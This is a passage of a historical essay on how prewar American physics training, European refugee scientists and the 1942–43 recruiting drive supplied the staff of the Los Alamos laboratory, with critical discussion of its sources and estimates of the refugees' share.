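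Accelerator skills spread as physicists moved between universities. According to Zorn and Parkinson, in 1934 only Berkeley, Caltech and Cambridge in England had successful university programs of nuclear research with accelerators. Randall, of Michigan, spent that autumn at Berkeley and Caltech to see how they worked. He hired Richard Crane, who had just finished a doctorate under Lauritsen, left his colleague James Cork in Berkeley for a term to learn about cyclotrons, and recruited Thornton from Lawrence's staff. A local trust gave $110,000 over five years, partly because Randall had involved the medical school. The Michigan cyclotron started up late in 1936, less than a year after construction got properly under way. Stanley Livingston, who had built the earliest cyclotrons with Lawrence, already had a smaller one running at Cornell, although Zorn and Parkinson call Michigan's the first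 outside Berkeley.

Michigan managed this while cutting salaries. Crane and Thornton were the physics department's only tenure-track appointments between 1927 and 1946. Twenty-three graduate students took part in the department's nuclear research between 1933 and 1941. During the war, Cork ran the cyclotron day and night for six months under an Army contract.

Lawrence's laboratory trained an important minority of American physicists, but most had no such experience of large projects. Ramsey recalled that a $5,000 grant seemed very large to Rabi's group, and that until Rabi worked on radar during the war, he was rather critical of Lawrence's taste for big equipment. Zorn and Parkinson say that physicists generally entered the war used to small budgets, one-off apparatus and little help from engineers.

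### Bethe's review articles

American physicists also lacked a good literature in English. John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, asked 45 leading physicists whether the country needed a journal of review articles. Many said yes, including Condon, who wrote in October 1928 that American laboratories were now better than those abroad but that young researchers had too little to read that would bring them up to date quickly. The journal became *Reviews of Modern Physics*. In 1932 it published Fermi's Michigan lectures on radiation, so people who had missed that summer school could study them.

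The journal did the same for nuclear physics on a larger scale in 1936 and 1937. Bethe, who had come to Cornell from Germany by way of England, wrote three long articles. The first, with Robert Bacher, covered the properties of nuclei at rest, including their masses, their magnetism and the forces that hold them together. The second, which Bethe wrote alone, covered the theory of nuclear reactions. The third, with Livingston, described the experimental instruments and collected the measurements. The articles ran to nearly 500 pages in total, and physicists called them "Bethe's Bible".

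Before Bethe's review articles, a newcomer had to assemble nuclear physics from scattered papers in several languages, which used different notation and sometimes contradicted one another. Bethe worked through the calculations himself, compared the results with the measurements and filled in gaps. Theorists could use the articles to learn how a number had been measured, and experimenters could find the formula needed to interpret it. Nobody seems to have measured how much time this saved. It probably meant that people from a dozen universities arrived at Los Alamos with the same definitions, often learned from the same pages.

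The three authors came to nuclear physics by different routes. Bethe learned theory in Germany, and Livingston learned to build machines in Berkeley. Bacher spent 1932–33 on the Michigan faculty, according to the American Institute of Physics' chronology of the department. At Los Alamos, Bethe led the Theoretical Division. Bacher led the Experimental Physics Division and, after the 1944 reorganisation, another division working on the bomb itself.

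### How the skills matched the wartime work

| Skill | Where physicists had practised it | Task at Los Alamos |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum scattering theory | European fellowships, the Michigan schools, Oppenheimer's group | Calculating how neutrons spread through material |
| Neutron measurement | Cyclotron laboratories and Fermi's group at Columbia | Measuring cross sections and the number of neutrons from each fission |
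| Accelerator operation | Berkeley, Caltech and the universities that copied their machines | Running the borrowed accelerators |
| Fast electronics | Counters for cosmic rays and radioactive decay, then radar | Detecting particles and timing very brief events |

The first three skills carried over with little change. Fast electronics is less clear, because many physicists improved their skills in it while working on radar between 1940 and 1943. Condon saw this happen at Westinghouse, which he had joined in 1937. He set up fellowships there for young PhDs to do basic research, and 30 or 40 people applied for the first five places in 1938. Some of the fellows used the company's new accelerator to show that gamma rays could split uranium. From late 1940, Condon moved them to microwave radar. Zorn and Parkinson note that few prewar physicists knew how to work with waves a few centimetres long,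 and that the techniques became generally available only through radar.

Some people therefore arrived at Los Alamos with two or three years of wartime training on top of their university education, which weakens the idea that the laboratory relied entirely on prewar skills. But the people who learned radar so quickly were already physicists, so this doesn't suggest that beginners could learn the work in two years.

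### Did Europeans bring modern physics to America?

Bethe wrote that before Oppenheimer, American theoretical physics had been "a provincial adjunct of Europe". Serber also thought the entirely European origin of quantum mechanics showed how weak American theory was in the 1920s. In the popular version of this history, American theory stayed weak until refugees from Hitler arrived and modernised it.

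Weiner argues that American physics was already strong by 1933, and the historians Stanley Coben and Silvan Schweber broadly agree. Coben emphasises the American scientists and foundations that organised the fellowships of the 1920s. Schweber emphasises the close connection between theory and experiment in American departments, which made their theorists unusually practical.

One of Weiner's main pieces of evidence is that a third of the 135 European physicists who received Rockefeller Foundation international fellowships between 1924 and 1930 chose the United States, more than went to any other country. This comparison is skewed toward the United States because all 135 were free to go there, while Germany's count leaves out German physicists, who would hardly have used an international fellowship to stay in Germany. Weiner also thinks the research facilities attracted them, which suggests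 that America had good laboratories more than good theory.

He also quotes John Slater, who chaired the physics department at MIT. Slater remembered a meeting in Chicago in 1933 where, for the first time, the visiting Europeans had come "to learn as much as to instruct". Slater knew the field well, but he was describing his own generation's success 35 years later. Ramsey, however, found when he studied at Cambridge in the mid-1930s that undergraduates there took courses, including Paul Dirac's on quantum mechanics, that American universities would have reserved for graduate students.

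Much of the disagreement disappears when experiment and theory are considered separately. American experimenters had caught up by the early 1930s and led the world in accelerators soon afterwards, but theory took longer. Van Vleck thought that young Americans joined in promptly in the late 1920s. Serber said that American theory became "comparable to the best" within 15 years of the discoveries of the 1920s, which could mean as late as the early 1940s. Americans learned nuclear theory from a book-length account written largely by Bethe, who had arrived in the United States only in 1935.

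Europeans helped American physics in two ways, which the popular version also conflates. In the 1920s they taught visiting Americans, and without that teaching Oppenheimer, Condon and Rabi would have had much less to pass on. The refugees of the 1930s joined departments where people could already understand their work. Bethe listed nine members of the group that met under Oppenheimer in 1942: Oppenheimer, Serber, Van Vleck, Konopinski, Edward Teller, Bethe himself and three of Oppenheimer's graduate students. Only Teller and Bethe had begun their careers in Europe. Weiner, Coben and Schweber therefore seem right that the United States had its own capable community of physicists before the refugees came.

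The refugees were much more prominent among the senior people who knew nuclear physics best. Fermi, Bethe, Bruno Rossi and Victor Weisskopf, who had all emigrated from Europe since 1933, lectured at Michigan between 1936 and 1941 and later worked at Los Alamos.

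## Refugee scientists from Europe

German universities belonged to the state, so the Nazi government could remove professors by changing the civil service law, which it did on 7 April 1933, 67 days after taking power. Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2013), in *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention*, quote the clause that forced civil servants "not of Aryan descent" to retire. Another clause covered people whose past politics made them suspect. The law at first exempted Jewish professors who had been civil servants since 1914, had fought in the First World War, or had lost a father or son in it, but they lost their posts after 1935.

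James Franck, a Nobel laureate at Göttingen, could have stayed because of his war service, but he resigned ten days after the law came in. The physicist Max Planck met Hitler and asked him to end the dismissals. *Science in Exile* (Brinson, 2006) retells Planck's later account, in which Hitler flew into such a rage that Planck could not continue. Germany extended the dismissals to Austria after annexing it in March 1938, and Mussolini introduced racial laws in Italy the same year.

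Estimates put the number of academics dismissed in all subjects between 1933 and 1935 at over 1,200, about half of whom emigrated. By the summer of 1939, some 2,000 German-speaking academics had left. German universities dismissed 13.6 per cent of their physicists in 1933 and 1934, compared with 13.1 per cent of chemists and 18.3 per cent of mathematicians. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Scientific Exodus* (2014) gives 25 per cent for physicists. The museum doesn't explain its figure, which may cover a longer period or a different group, so the lower one seems safer. Either percentage understates the loss, because the museum counts eleven past or future Nobel laureates among the dismissed physicists.

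Some of the scientists who left had no permanent post. Edward Teller, a young Hungarian Jew working in Germany, later called it "a foregone conclusion" that he would have to go. He won a Rockefeller fellowship to work with Niels Bohr in Copenhagen and moved to the United States in 1935.

### Who found the posts, and who paid

William Beveridge and Lionel Robbins, of the London School of Economics, were on holiday in Vienna when they read the first list of dismissals. Back home, they started a fund among their colleagues. The Academic Assistance Council, a national body with Ernest Rutherford as its figurehead, followed in May 1933. It helped match refugees with university jobs and gave them grants to live on until they found permanent work. Married scholars received £250 a year and single scholars £182, which Brinson calls the barest subsistence.

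By May 1934 the Council had placed 178 scholars, mostly in temporary research posts. Cambridge took 31, and Oxford and University College London took 17 each. Jewish organisations also gave grants, and Imperial Chemical Industries paid for some of the most eminent scientists, chiefly at Oxford. The British cabinet hoped to attract distinguished refugees but insisted that they cost the taxpayer nothing.

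British universities had recently cut staff and salaries, and the physicist Rudolf Peierls recalled that almost no posts opened unless someone resigned, retired or died. Many academics saw the refugees as competitors, and some were antisemitic. Henry Tizard, the rector of Imperial College in London, wrote in 1935 that many of his governors thought they had "done quite enough for displaced scientists already". The chemist Eugen Glückauf worked at Imperial without pay at first, and was later living on a Council grant of £120 a year when he married.

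Imperial also missed the chance to host Leo Szilard, the Hungarian physicist who had thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In 1934 he wanted laboratory space to investigate it. George Thomson, the professor of physics, showed little interest and insisted on the right to publish the results. Szilard refused, because he didn't want German scientists to read them, and went to Oxford instead.

A small group of academics and philanthropists in New York founded the Emergency Committee in Aid of Displaced German Scholars, later "Foreign Scholars", in 1933. According to the New York Public Library's *Emergency Committee in Aid of Displaced Foreign Scholars records* (2013), the Committee raised its money mainly from foundations and paid it to universities, which employed the refugees. About 6,000 scholars and professionals appealed to it over twelve years, and it gave grants for 335 of them.

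The Rockefeller Foundation had largely stopped paying for physics at American universities, but it also supported refugee scholars, typically by paying half their salaries. The Rockefeller Archive Center counts 303 scholars aided under the foundation's programs. The two totals can't be added together, since some scholars may have received money from both sources. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency reported that academic committees in many countries had raised about $1 million over two years and that $340,000 had come from Rockefeller.

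The Foundation paid half of a refugee's salary, so a university had to want the refugee enough to find the other half. That must have favoured people with reputations, as the Foundation intended. When its officers debated an emergency program in 1940, one proposed to "shop for the best". Another worried about confusing "the hardboiled desire to save intellect and the humanitarian desire to save lives". They settled on scholars who were outstanding, still in their productive years, and sure of a teaching post for at least two years. The last condition was also a visa requirement, so a refugee who couldn't find a job might not get into the country. Of the 89 scholars in the program, 52 reached the United States and took up posts.

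Antisemitism made such posts harder to find. Edward R. Murrow, who worked for the Emergency Committee before he became a broadcaster, complained of "general indifference" in the universities. In a passage quoted in Wilson College's *Edward R. Murrow*, he blamed this partly on antisemitism, which he thought was growing quickly. American Jews faced the same obstacle. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, Berkeley's physics chairman refused Robert Serber a position because "one Jew on the faculty is enough", and Columbia and Bell Labs turned Richard Feynman away, citing quotas. In departments with such limits, refugees competed for very few places with people such as Serber and Feynman.

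### How many physicists reached the United States

Weiner puts the number of refugee physicists at about 100. They made up about 2 per cent of the 4,600 physicists working in 1941, and perhaps 4 per cent of those with doctorates. By the late 1930s, American universities were producing more than 100 physicists a year.

The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History says that the Emergency Committee welcomed more than 300 scholars, about 100 of them physicists. If so, nearly a third of the Committee's scholars were physicists, and the Committee helped almost every refugee physicist in Weiner's count. I suspect that someone mistook Weiner's total for the number of physicists the Committee helped.

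Popular accounts also overstate the number of refugees by including earlier immigrants. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *List of European Refugees* has 39 names under the heading of people involved with the Manhattan Project. They include Isidor Rabi, whom the museum's own article on the exodus classes as a peacetime immigrant, and Samuel Goudsmit, who was teaching at Michigan in the 1920s. John von Neumann and Eugene Wigner are also listed, though Princeton had hired both in 1930. The Nazis may have ended any chance of their returning to Germany, but didn't cause them to leave. The list also includes Fermi's wife and two children, and Albert Einstein, who didn't work on the bomb.

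Moser and colleagues make the same mistake when they name five émigrés as the core of the Manhattan Project: Szilard, Wigner, Teller, von Neumann and Bethe. Princeton had hired two of them, Wigner and von Neumann, in 1930.

### Four routes from dismissal to the bomb

Hans Bethe was teaching at Tübingen when a student told him that he had lost his job. The Nazis considered him Jewish, though he didn't think of himself that way. He wrote to Hans Geiger, a senior colleague, for advice and received what he remembered as "a very cold letter" without a word of regret. Bethe spent short periods in Munich, Manchester and Copenhagen before Cornell gave him a post in 1935. In the eight years before Los Alamos opened, he wrote the review articles from which American physicists learned nuclear theory. At Los Alamos he led the Theoretical Division.

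Enrico Fermi and his wife Laura, who was Jewish, left Italy for the United States because of Italy's 1938 anti-Jewish laws. He worked at Columbia and then in Chicago, where he directed construction of the first nuclear reactor. He later moved to Los Alamos.

Emilio Segrè, who was Jewish, left because of the same laws. He went to Berkeley, where his mistaken analysis delayed the discovery of element 93. At Los Alamos he led the group whose measurements in 1944 ruled out a gun-type plutonium bomb.

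Otto Frisch, an Austrian, took longest to reach America. The Rockefeller Foundation rejected his application for a fellowship, but he happened to meet Bohr, who was looking for ways to help persecuted scientists. Frisch worked briefly in London, then joined Bohr in Copenhagen. He later described Bohr's annual conference there as a "labor exchange", where refugees heard about jobs. In 1938 he and his aunt, the physicist Lise Meitner, explained Hahn and Strassmann's uranium results. According to the Centre for Scientific Archives, Frisch also did an experiment to confirm the explanation and gave fission its name. He moved to Birmingham, then to Liverpool, and in 1943 to Los Alamos, where he led the group that first demonstrated the critical mass of uranium-235.

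All four were productive researchers before they left Europe, so the United States and Britain gained their skills without paying to train them. But both countries had to support them for several years before anyone could have known that their work would matter in a war.

### How security rules steered Frisch and Peierls to fission

Peierls had been a professor at Birmingham since 1937. When war broke out, he and his wife became enemy aliens because they had come from Germany. According to *1940–45*, a chapter on his war years, a tribunal put them in a category with few restrictions on daily life. Britain naturalised him in February 1940, but limits on his research remained a problem throughout the first year of the war.

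Mark Oliphant, who had recruited both Peierls and Frisch, was working on radar. *Making the Jitterbug Work* (Roff, 2019) explains that neither refugee had clearance for it. They could work on fission because hardly anyone in authority thought it would matter. British universities had done some research on a possible bomb in 1939, but Fakley writes in *The British Mission* that the early results were discouraging and that the government moved resources to more promising projects once the war began.

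In March 1940 Frisch and Peierls calculated that a fairly small mass of pure uranium-235, rather than natural uranium, would sustain a chain reaction with the fast neutrons released by each fission. A weapon needed fast neutrons because a reaction that relied on slowed ones would be too slow, and the material would blow itself apart before much of it had split. Their memorandum also outlined how to assemble a bomb and discussed its radioactive fallout and the morality of using it.

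According to the Linda Hall Library, Peierls typed the memorandum himself because he and Frisch didn't want to trust a secretary. Oliphant passed it to Tizard, the rector who had been reluctant to take refugees at Imperial. The government set up a committee to investigate, soon called the MAUD Committee, and classified the memorandum so strictly that, according to the University of Birmingham, the two "enemy aliens" were not allowed to see it again. (Only Frisch was still an enemy alien by then, since Peierls had become British the month before.) At first they were told nothing about the committee's work, but they eventually joined one of its subcommittees.

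The security rules kept Frisch and Peierls, two very good physicists, out of the most urgent military research. That left them free to think about a fission bomb, which looked unpromising at the time. Nobody planned this, and if the government had taken the bomb seriously in 1939, the same rules would probably have kept them away from it too.

### The British Mission and Klaus Fuchs

The refugees in Britain reached Los Alamos late. The American and British governments largely stopped sharing information in 1942, after the US Army took over the project, and resumed only with the Quebec Agreement of August 1943. The British then learned that the Americans expected to spend over $1 billion, while Britain was spending about half a million pounds a year. James Chadwick, the senior scientific adviser to the British, concluded that Britain should give up on building its own bomb during the war and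 send its scientists to help the Americans.

About 35 scientists went to Lawrence's laboratory at Berkeley and 19 to Los Alamos. Those at Los Alamos joined existing groups, but not the ones that prepared plutonium or studied its chemistry and metallurgy. Most arrived in 1944, so they weren't among the first few hundred people the laboratory recruited in 1943.

Fakley lists all 19 by name. Frisch, Peierls, Klaus Fuchs and Joseph Rotblat were refugees. So was George Placzek, a Moravian physicist who lost many of his family in the Holocaust. *Los Alamos and the British Mission* (Piccolo, 2023) also counts Boris Davison among those who fled the Nazis, but he came from Russia, so his case is doubtful. Five or six of the 19 were therefore refugees, or between a quarter and a third.

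Piccolo's totals need some care because the article mentions 15 British nationals and names seven refugees, which makes 22 people in a mission of 19. Bohr, who came as a consultant, and his son Aage are two of the seven, but neither is on Fakley's list. Nationality is also a poor guide to who was a refugee, since someone like Peierls could be both a refugee and a British national.

Fuchs was the most damaging member of the Mission. He was a German communist who had fled to England in 1933 after a violent encounter with the Nazis, and at Los Alamos he passed detailed information about the bomb to the Soviet Union. His case shows how hard it was to judge refugees by their politics. Hostility to the Nazis was a good reason to trust someone in a war against Germany, but a refugee who was hostile to them could still be loyal to the Soviet Union, as Fuchs was.

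Keeping out all the refugees would have prevented Fuchs's espionage, but the laboratory would also have lost Bethe, Fermi, Frisch and the rest. It still wouldn't have been secure, because Theodore Hall, a young physicist born in New York, also gave the Soviet Union information from Los Alamos.

### What share of the laboratory were refugees?

Nobody seems to have published a count of refugees among the scientists at Los Alamos, so any figure is a rough estimate. About a dozen refugees who worked there are well known: Bethe, Fermi, Segrè, Rossi, Weisskopf, Teller, the five from the British Mission and the chemist Lilli Hornig, whose family had left Berlin after the Nazis threatened her father. Doubling that to allow for less famous people gives about 25. In July 1945 the laboratory had about 1,250 civilian employees, many of them technicians, machinists and office staff. If between a third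 and a half were scientists, refugees were about 5 per cent of the scientists. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

The share of refugees was much higher among the leaders. Los Alamos National Laboratory, using a roster from May 1945, says that about two thirds of the Theoretical Division's leaders were Jewish. Not all of them were refugees, though the figure is sometimes read that way. Of the eight described in the laboratory's article, Bethe, Weisskopf, Peierls and Placzek were refugees, Serber, Feynman and Joseph Hirschfelder were born in the United States, and von Neumann had emigrated before the Nazis came to power. If these eight were the whole two thirds, there were about twelve leaders in all, and a third of them were refugees.

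| Group | Members | Refugees | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicists in the United States, 1941 | 4,600 | About 100 | 2% |
| Los Alamos scientists, 1945 | 400 to 600 (assumed) | About 25 (estimated) | 4 to 6% |
| Oppenheimer's bomb-design group, 1942 | 9 | 2 | 22% |
| British Mission at Los Alamos | 19 | 5 or 6 | 26 to 32% |
| Theoretical Division leaders, May 1945 | About 12 | 4 | About a third |
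| British Mission members who headed joint groups | 6 | 3 | 50% |

Some of these groups are so small that one person more or less would change the percentages a good deal, though the percentages are consistent with one another. Refugees were a small share of physicists in general but were common among those who led theoretical work. This is roughly what one would expect, since the committees and foundations had chosen people with strong reputations, and several of the refugees had helped to create nuclear physics.

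### What émigré chemists taught Americans

Refugees may also have contributed by teaching people who later worked on the bomb. This is hard to measure in physics because wartime work was often secret and physicists rarely patented it. Moser and colleagues instead studied chemists, who often patent their inventions.

The study covered 535 chemists at German and Austrian universities. The Nazis dismissed 93 of them, and 26 of those later worked in the United States. The researchers examined American patents from 1920 to 1970 in 166 fields where at least one of the 535 had a patent. Émigrés to the United States had patents in 60 of these fields, and the other 106 served as a comparison. After 1933, patenting by American inventors grew by 31 per cent more in the émigrés' fields than in the others.

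That comparison could mislead if the émigrés had chosen fields that were about to grow anyway. Moser and colleagues therefore used the fields in which dismissed chemists had worked before 1933, when they couldn't have been choosing with an American career in mind. The estimated increase rose to 71 per cent, which the researchers take to mean that the first figure was too low, perhaps because antisemitic employers had kept the émigrés out of the most promising fields. The chemical company Du Pont, for instance, turned down the biochemist Carl Neuberg because he "looked" too Jewish. The estimates shrink when the researchers account for each field's own growth trend before 1933, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

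Most of the increase in patenting came from Americans new to these fields, most of whom had never patented in any of the 166 fields. Inventors already working in them didn't become more productive. The émigrés therefore seem to have drawn people into their subjects, much as Bethe drew students into nuclear physics at Cornell. This took time, as the émigrés' co-inventors became active mainly after 1940 and were still patenting in the 1950s.

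In *Peer effects in science*, Fabian Waldinger compared scientists in Germany who had lost colleagues to the Nazi dismissals with scientists who hadn't, and found no evidence that the loss made those who stayed less productive. But Moser and colleagues cite his other studies, which found that doctoral students did worse and that departments declined for a long time because they hired weaker replacements. Losing good colleagues apparently harmed the training of new scientists more than the work of established ones.

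Although none of this evidence is about the bomb, it suggests that a country gains more from refugee scientists if they arrive years before it needs them, because they have time to teach. Bethe, who came in 1935, had that time, unlike the members of the British Mission.

### Were the refugees indispensable?

According to Fakley, General Groves often praised the British contribution but added that the United States could have got along without it. Groves was talking about British help in general, and he wasn't a neutral judge because he ran the American project. Fakley thinks there is no objective way to measure what the British contributed.

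The refugees were probably replaceable as extra staff. Los Alamos could have found about 25 other people among the several thousand physicists already in the country, though only by taking them from radar or other war work. Important ideas also came from people who weren't refugees. James Tuck, a British member of the Mission, suggested the explosive lenses that made it possible to squeeze the plutonium evenly.

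Replacing the senior theorists would have been harder. The United States had Oppenheimer, Serber, Van Vleck and others, but few Americans knew nuclear theory as well as Bethe did. Without Bethe, Fermi, Weisskopf, Peierls and Placzek, the laboratory would have had to give their jobs to younger or less experienced people. It might still have succeeded, but more slowly.

The case for calling refugees indispensable is strongest for the years before Los Alamos existed. Frisch and Peierls revived a British effort that was losing support. The MAUD Committee confirmed their main conclusion, and in 1941 the Americans reviewing the uranium question had copies of its reports. That November the Americans came to very similar conclusions, although they were less optimistic about cost and time. Roosevelt then ordered an all-out program. Refugees were also involved in the American project from its beginning.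 Szilard, for example, helped bring about Einstein's letter to the president.

American physicists might well have reached the same conclusions without the refugees. When British scientists visited Washington in the autumn of 1940, they found American research similar to their own, though less urgent. At Berkeley, Lawrence's laboratory was already working on plutonium, which the MAUD Committee had treated as secondary. The refugees therefore probably helped mainly by saving time at this stage. Nobody knows how much time they saved, but the first test took place only about a month before Japan surrendered, so even a short delay in 1941 might have left the United States without a bomb to use in the war.

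## Recruiting the laboratory's staff in 1942 and 1943

In June 1942 the leaders of the American uranium program gave Oppenheimer charge of research on fast neutrons, which in practice meant the physics of the bomb. He replaced Gregory Breit, who according to the American Institute of Physics had resigned in May. The work formally belonged to the Met Lab, but its staff were busy with reactors, so Oppenheimer stayed in Berkeley with a few theorists. John Manley of the Met Lab helped him coordinate measurements at other universities. Nine months later Oppenheimer was in New Mexico assembling a laboratory staff, many of whom he or his colleagues had known for years.

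### The Berkeley conference

Oppenheimer began by gathering theorists in Berkeley for the summer to review what physicists knew about a fission bomb. The laboratory's official history, *Manhattan District History, Project Y, the Los Alamos Project* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961), names nine participants: Oppenheimer, Serber, Van Vleck, Teller, Bethe, Konopinski, Bloch and two of Oppenheimer's students, Stanley Frankel and Eldred Nelson. *The Berkeley summer study* (Seidel, 1992) adds Richard Tolman of Caltech, and Bethe did not mention Bloch when he recalled the group in 1996. Bloch was Swiss and had left Germany in 1933, so if he was there, three of the nine were refugees rather than two.

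Nearly all nine had studied or worked with at least one of the others. Serber had been Van Vleck's student and then Oppenheimer's postdoctoral fellow. Bloch's students had shared seminars with Oppenheimer's. Bethe and Teller had written a paper on shock waves together, and Bethe called Konopinski an old collaborator. Five of the nine (Oppenheimer, Serber, Bethe, Teller and Konopinski) also appear on the American Institute of Physics' list of Met Lab theorists for 1942.

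In Web of Stories' *Invitation from Oppenheimer to join the Manhattan Project*, Bethe describes how he came to Berkeley. He was working on radar at the MIT Radiation Laboratory and expected to stay for the rest of the war. Oppenheimer telephoned, said he needed him for another project, and made it clear that the project concerned uranium fission, though Bethe could not remember how he had done so. On the way west, Bethe stopped in Chicago and learned that Fermi would very probably get a chain reaction going. At Berkeley, he found that Serber and the students had already worked out the theory of the explosion, and the visitors mostly listened.

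The official history dates the call for the conference to late June. According to HistoryNet, Oppenheimer took two rooms at the top of Berkeley's physics building from the second week of July. Both could be right if he sent out the invitations in June. Bethe remembered the meeting lasting about two months, much longer than the group needed for its original subject. Serber recalled that everyone seemed to think the fission bomb was settled and wanted to "talk about something interesting", which turned out to be Teller's idea for a fusion bomb.

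The theorists concluded that a fission bomb would take a major scientific and technical effort. They also needed better measurements, which were coming from small groups at nine institutions: California, Stanford, Chicago, Cornell, Purdue, Minnesota, Wisconsin, the Rice Institute in Texas and the Carnegie Institution in Washington. Distance and secrecy rules made the groups hard to coordinate. By October 1942 the project's leaders had decided to bring the work together in one laboratory.

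Eight of the nine people on the conference's official list later went to Los Alamos, although Bloch soon left. The conference gave Oppenheimer a core group of theorists who already knew the problem and had spent a summer arguing about it together, though it had not been called to recruit them.

### Few physicists were free

Oppenheimer expected to start with the people who had been measuring and calculating for him, but he soon saw they were too few. At the end of November 1942 he warned James Conant that he could not do the job without substantially more staff. Conant was president of Harvard and headed the National Defense Research Committee, which oversaw much of the country's civilian weapons research, so he had influence with the employers of the physicists Oppenheimer wanted.

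Most of those physicists already had war work. Seidel (1993), in *"Military laboratory" evolves into academic outpost*, names three projects that had taken many of the nuclear physicists: radar at MIT, plutonium at the Met Lab and Ernest Lawrence's uranium separation at Berkeley. Oppenheimer could not freely recruit from the last two, because Los Alamos would have no fissile material for a bomb unless one of them succeeded.

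Oppenheimer also had to recruit people without telling them where they would work or for how long. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Staff Badge Photos*, recruiters could give scientists some idea of the work, but technicians and administrators had to accept jobs without knowing what or where they were, and scientists could not tell their wives where they were going or why. Physicists were easier to recruit because they could work out from a few hints why the project mattered, whereas a machinist had to take it on trust. Even so, Oppenheimer recalled that many scientists and their families disliked the idea of "disappearing into the desert" for an indefinite period under partly military control.

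The laboratory did not try to outbid other employers. It paid younger scientists on a government scale based on their degrees and the years since they earned them. Others came on a "no loss no gain" basis, so professors on ten-month salaries received the same monthly rate for twelve months. People from industry therefore earned more than academics, and some technicians earned more than the younger scientists. Hawkins and colleagues mention interest in the work and a belief in its importance, but say little else about what persuaded people to come.

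Protection from the draft may have helped recruit younger men, since most of the scientific staff were of an age to be called up. But Ben Diven, a graduate student at Berkeley, felt by the end of 1942 that he ought to be in uniform like his friends, and planned to join the Navy (Diven, 1983). Oppenheimer called him in and offered to arrange an Army commission at a place where he could do more good. The commission never came through, but Diven went anyway. He arrived in Albuquerque on 13 March 1943, two days before Oppenheimer reached Santa Fe, and found only three other staff members on site.

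### Conant's rule

Oppenheimer's first large group of recruits came from Princeton, where Robert Wilson's team had been developing the isotron, a method of separating uranium. Lawrence closed the project because he thought his own method would work better. Wilson said this left "a research team without a problem", with plenty of spirit and technique but nothing to do. The whole team signed up for Los Alamos.

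Henry Smyth, the Princeton professor in charge of the isotron project, had not been told about the recruiting, and he complained to Conant that Oppenheimer had taken his best physicists. Conant then made it a rule that he would first ask the head of a candidate's department or laboratory, and Oppenheimer would approach the candidate only after the head had agreed. If the candidate hesitated, Conant, Groves or both would write to explain how important the sacrifice was.

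The rule let other directors refuse, and some did. Lawrence would not release Franz Kurie. Harvard kept Van Vleck, even though its president, Conant, had strong reason to want him at Los Alamos. Van Vleck did visit in April 1943 as a member of the committee that reviewed the laboratory's plans. Oppenheimer also failed to get Carl Anderson and Wolfgang Panofsky of Caltech. Seidel writes that Oppenheimer set out to recruit 33 physicists and only 15 came.

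Seidel does not say how many of the other 18 turned Oppenheimer down themselves and how many had employers who would not release them. A success rate of 45 per cent is low in either case for a project with the government's highest priority. Conant could presumably have overruled more of the directors, but Oppenheimer depended on several of them for materials, measurements and further staff, and another dispute like the one with Smyth might have hurt him more than one additional physicist would have helped.

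### Bacher, Rabi and the Army

In January 1943 Oppenheimer told Conant that only one of the men he had approached, Robert Bacher, had agreed to come. Oppenheimer presumably meant people outside the groups already working for him. Bacher was a Cornell physicist on leave at the MIT Radiation Laboratory, and his agreement was only tentative.

One reason was that Groves wanted a military laboratory whose scientists served as Army officers, and Oppenheimer had accepted this. On 30 January Oppenheimer met Bacher, Isidor Rabi (the deputy director of the MIT laboratory), Edwin McMillan and Luis Alvarez at the Biltmore Hotel in New York. Bacher asked who would have final authority over the laboratory, and later said it took some time to get the answer out of Oppenheimer. He and Rabi were horrified when they heard it.

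They argued that military control would cause friction, damage morale and, more seriously, require the staff to follow a superior officer's orders even on scientific questions. Bacher and Bethe had both dealt with Army officers while working on radar, and thought a military organisation too rigid for research. Oppenheimer warned Conant that physicists would stick together on this, and that if the conditions were not met, the laboratory might lose people who had already agreed to come and the group from MIT.

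Groves and Conant settled the matter in a letter of 25 February, which Oppenheimer was allowed to show to candidates. The laboratory would be strictly civilian while it did research. Once it began dangerous large-scale experiments, and not before 1 January 1944, its scientific staff would be commissioned officers. Nobody hired as a civilian would have to accept a commission. Oppenheimer would be responsible for the scientific work and for secrecy among the civilian staff. Groves never raised the issue again, and the scientists never wore uniforms.

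Bethe and Bacher came, though Bacher submitted a resignation that would take effect if the laboratory became military. Rabi refused to leave MIT, but attended the laboratory's first conferences and became an important consultant. Fermi could not leave his work in Chicago until 1944. Despite the compromise, Bloch left to work on radar, and Edward Condon, Oppenheimer's deputy, resigned on 26 April because he thought Groves's restrictions on contact with other sites would cripple the project.

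This episode shows how much bargaining power the physicists had. A few people in one hotel room got the Army to change its plans because Groves could not replace them and knew others would listen to them. An employer with more qualified candidates could have ignored them.

### Whole groups and their machines

Hawkins and colleagues name 29 people from 18 institutions among the initial scientific staff. Eight of them brought groups: Emilio Segrè and Joseph Kennedy from Berkeley, Wilson from Princeton, Manley from the Met Lab, and team leaders from Minnesota, Wisconsin, Stanford and Purdue. Thirteen of the 29 had studied or worked under Oppenheimer or attended the Berkeley conference.

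Recruiting a group was more efficient than recruiting its members one by one. Oppenheimer had to persuade only the leader, who could usually persuade the rest, and the members already knew their equipment and who was good at what. Before leaving for New Mexico, Wilson's team went to Harvard, learned to run its cyclotron and took it apart for shipping. John McKibben's group brought the electrostatic generators from Wisconsin, and Manley's group brought the accelerator from Illinois. The Berkeley group brought apparatus for chemistry and low-temperature work. Hawkins and colleagues judged that bringing this equipment let the laboratory start work much earlier than if it had ordered everything new.

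The physicists also knew what their machines needed. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *University Partners* (2014), Wilson recalls visiting the unfinished cyclotron building and noticing that the power cables were too thin for the distance they had to cover. The officer in charge refused to rewire the building until Oppenheimer wrote to Groves.

Manley had pestered Oppenheimer for months for an organisation chart. According to Seidel's *Here's your damned organization chart*, Oppenheimer finally threw one at him in January. The research divisions largely followed academic subjects: theoretical physics, experimental physics, and chemistry and metallurgy. Within experimental physics, Wilson led the cyclotron group, John Williams of Minnesota the electrostatic generator group, and Manley the group that used the Illinois accelerator. Much of the new laboratory therefore consisted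 of working groups that universities had already built.

### Serber's lectures

The new arrivals knew nuclear physics, but some had more experience with the bomb than others. Someone from Berkeley might have worked on it for a year, while someone from MIT had been designing radar. In April 1943 Serber gave five lectures, which Hawkins and colleagues call "a kind of indoctrination course", to give them all the same knowledge of the bomb.

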